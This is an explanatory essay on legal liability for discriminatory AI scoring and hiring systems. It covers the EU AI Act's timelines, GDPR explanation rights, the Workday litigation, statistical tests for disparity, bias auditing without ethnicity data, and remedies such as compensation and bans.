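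The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party controls. A developer should answer for bias that it built into the model and could have found. A deployer should answer for its choice of system, how it configures that system and what it does with the results. Letting a claimant sue both would prevent either from escaping liability simply by blaming the other.

### What the newer AI rules add

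The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty, but it is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it will take effect three months or more after five parties ratify it, including at least three of its member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council of Europe, had ratified it.

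Each party can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its own AI Act, so the convention will probably add little to what companies there already have to do.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must monitor the system and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system, public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score individuals, must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

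These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, records that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

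The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) focuses more on equality but is not binding. It asks states to consider giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems, and suggests they may assess whether developers and deployers should be liable for discrimination without proof of fault. It also warns that a system may comply with every law on AI and still discriminate.

The welfare agency from the earlier example could document its data, test its model, warn recipients and have an official review every flag, yet still wrongly flag people in group A more than three times as often as people in group B. The AI Act sets no maximum for such a gap. Complying with the Act is therefore no defence to a claim under equality law, although the documents the Act requires could help a claimant prove one.

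### Learning about the system

A claimant first has to find out that a system was involved. Mobley could only infer this from the speed of his rejections. In another Californian lawsuit, mentioned by HR Dive, applicants accuse Eightfold AI of compiling reports on them without their knowledge. The Council of Europe recommends that deployers explain a system's role to the people affected and that states consider public registers of important systems. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform people, but only from December 2027.

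The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the leading judgment on what this means. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor.

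According to the judgment on BAILII, the company told her only that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even showed that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate in 2019, but she received nothing more and had to go back to court to enforce the ruling.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be more appropriate. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

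This is very useful for proving direct discrimination, because it can produce the counterfactual such a claim needs. If the company has to admit that a man with the same file would have got the contract, the woman has strong evidence. The ruling also helps because it applied to the company that calculated the score, which knows more about the score than the phone operator does.

The right to an explanation helps much less with indirect discrimination, because an explanation of one person's score does not show how often the model wrongly rejects women and men overall. The right also covers only fully automated decisions, although the same court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that calculating a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The woman had to wait more than five years after the first ruling to learn what explanation the company owed her.

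In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's documents, but this has not given Mobley's lawyers the data they need. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

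The court ordered Workday to hand over official reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers. If many companies follow this advice, they may know about disparities that the people affected cannot prove.

### From statistics to a presumption

Under the EU equality directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. Statistics can raise the presumption, as they did in *D.H.* and in the Dutch case about Meta's job advertisements, but the difference between groups must be too large to be plausibly due to chance.

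Suppose an employer interviews 10 of 100 younger applicants and 6 of 100 older ones. A common test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of the difference that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (rate 1 − rate 2) / √[ *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *p* is the rate for both groups combined (8%), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. *z* is about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. With the same rates and 500 applicants in each group, *z* is 2.3, and chance alone would produce such a gap about 2% of the time. American courts often look for a *z* above two or three.

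Class actions matter partly because applicants to a single employer may be too few to prove a disparity that is obvious across a hundred employers. But adding all the applications together can be misleading. If older people tend to apply for jobs that attract more competition, they will do worse overall even if every employer treats older and younger applicants alike. An expert should therefore compare age groups within similar jobs and then combine the results, which partly meets Workday's demand for a job-by-job analysis.

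Workday also points out that applicants in the age group report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that the software was responsible, but the feature could still widen the gap between age groups. Suppose employers without the feature interview 10% of younger and 9% of older applicants, while employers with it interview 10% and 6%. Most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing from either kind of employer, but the gap would be four times as large where the feature was on. To check for such a gap, the plaintiffs need the applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data they have obtained.

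The EU's Court of Justice has helped claimants who lack information. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system that its staff could not understand. The court held that if women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, and the pay system lacks all transparency, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory. The same reasoning suits an opaque scoring model well, though a claimant still needs the average scores for each group.

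In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a Russian-born software engineer and did not tell her whom it had hired. The court ruled that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. The Council of Europe recommendation suggests shifting the burden of proof especially where a developer or deployer allegedly did nothing to prevent bias, and where it failed to disclose information it was obliged to provide.

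It is reasonable to make a company disprove bias in software that it bought and cannot inspect, because the company chose the software and could have asked for test results before using it, whereas the applicant had no say. Once the burden shifts, the company can still defend itself by showing that something else caused the difference or, if the discrimination is indirect, that it was justified.

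### Checking for bias without collecting ethnicity

An agency that does not know people's ethnicity cannot directly calculate separate error rates for ethnic groups. The GDPR prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The Dutch tax administration's misuse of nationality records shows why people might not want an agency to hold such information. Differences in error rates by age or sex are easier to test for because this prohibition does not cover data on age or sex.

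The AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The data must be strictly necessary, which means among other things that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must not pass the data on and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had called in January 2026 for a test of strict necessity.

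The amendment explicitly states that this permission does not oblige deployers, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. The permission helps companies to check themselves more than it helps claimants, whose experts may not see the data and may find that the company has already deleted it. A sensible company would keep the totals for each group, which do not identify anyone. If it kept none, a claimant could try to use their absence against it, as in *Meister*.

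An agency can sometimes avoid holding sensitive data by relying on official statistics, as in the Dutch student grants case. It can also guess ethnicity from surnames, but this is less accurate.

Suppose an auditor applies this method to the welfare agency's model. The method correctly places 80% of group A in group A but also puts 5% of group B there, and these mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged. Among correctly paid people, the measured false positive rates would be 13.3% for group A and 5.3% for group B, compared with true rates of 15.6% and 4.7%, so the audit would understate the disparity. If an audit like this still finds a large gap, the agency cannot dismiss the result as imprecise without evidence that the mistakes are linked to flagging.

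### A public body's duty to investigate

The *Bridges* case shows how demanding the equality duty of British public authorities can be. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of cameras that compared the faces of people in public places with a list of wanted people. The force said it had no evidence that its software was biased, and Bridges could not prove that it was.

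The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had breached its duty anyway, because it had never tried to find out whether the system was biased, either itself or through an independent test. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that the police still had to meet the duty and could not delegate it. The system also immediately deleted the faces of passers-by who matched nobody, which protected their privacy but made it harder to calculate how often it wrongly matched people from each group.

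*Bridges* therefore reverses the usual order of proof. The claimant did not need statistical evidence of bias, because the force breached its duty by not knowing whether its software was biased. Private employers do not have this duty in the same form. A public body that tests its software and finds a disparity may satisfy the duty but still discriminate if it keeps using the software. But requiring authorities to test at least produces the evidence that the next claimant needs.

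### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop using the system. In 2023 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the photographs it had collected and the algorithms built from them. The Federal Trade Commission had accused the company of wrongly treating customers as shoplifters, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents. Ending such a system stops the discrimination it causes but doesn't compensate the people already harmed. It may not help future applicants either, if the employees who replace the software are more biased.

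Reconsidering old cases can restore a lost benefit, as long as the new decision does not rely on the same score. Nobody can tell which of the people wrongly flagged in group A were flagged because of the disparity, so the welfare agency should reopen all their cases, just as the Dutch state chose a general refund for students. A new decision usually comes too late if someone else now holds the job a person was denied.

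Compensation can cover the lost benefit, the discrimination itself or both. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a man applied for a job that a German company had advertised only for women. The EU's Court of Justice held that national law could cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without the discrimination, but not for those who would have. The case is closer to premise 4 than *Feryn* is, because an actual applicant could receive compensation for discrimination that did not change the result.

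Compensation has to be more than symbolic. In *Von Colson* (1984), two women had applied to work at a German prison for men, and the national court thought it could award one of them only her travel expenses of 7.20 marks. The EU court ruled that compensation must be high enough to deter employers.

Full payment may not be a sufficient remedy for discrimination. In *Braathens* (2021), a passenger of Chilean origin complained that a Swedish airline had singled him out for an extra security check because of his ethnicity. The airline offered to pay the whole sum he claimed but denied discrimination, and Swedish law allowed the court to order payment without examining whether there had been any. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to have a court decide that question. The same principle would matter to someone who sued over a biased model, since a company might willingly pay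 one claimant to avoid a ruling on software it uses for everyone.

Correcting the model removes the source of the discrimination only if it changes the results, and deleting a column for ethnicity may not do that. For this reason the Council of Europe recommends monitoring to prevent discrimination from recurring, and a ban on certain uses where necessary. Compensation alone is a weak incentive to correct the model. If 20 of the people whom the welfare agency wrongly flagged each won €1,000 a year, the agency would pay €20,000 a year, which may be far less than a better model would cost. In *D.H.*, the Strasbourg Court awarded each of the eighteen Roma applicants €4,000, but Czech schools continued to segregate Roma pupils.

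The Finnish tribunal that ruled against Svea Ekonomi had no power to award compensation, so the man who had been refused credit received no money. But its order carried the threat of a fine, which gave the company a reason to stop scoring other applicants in the same way.
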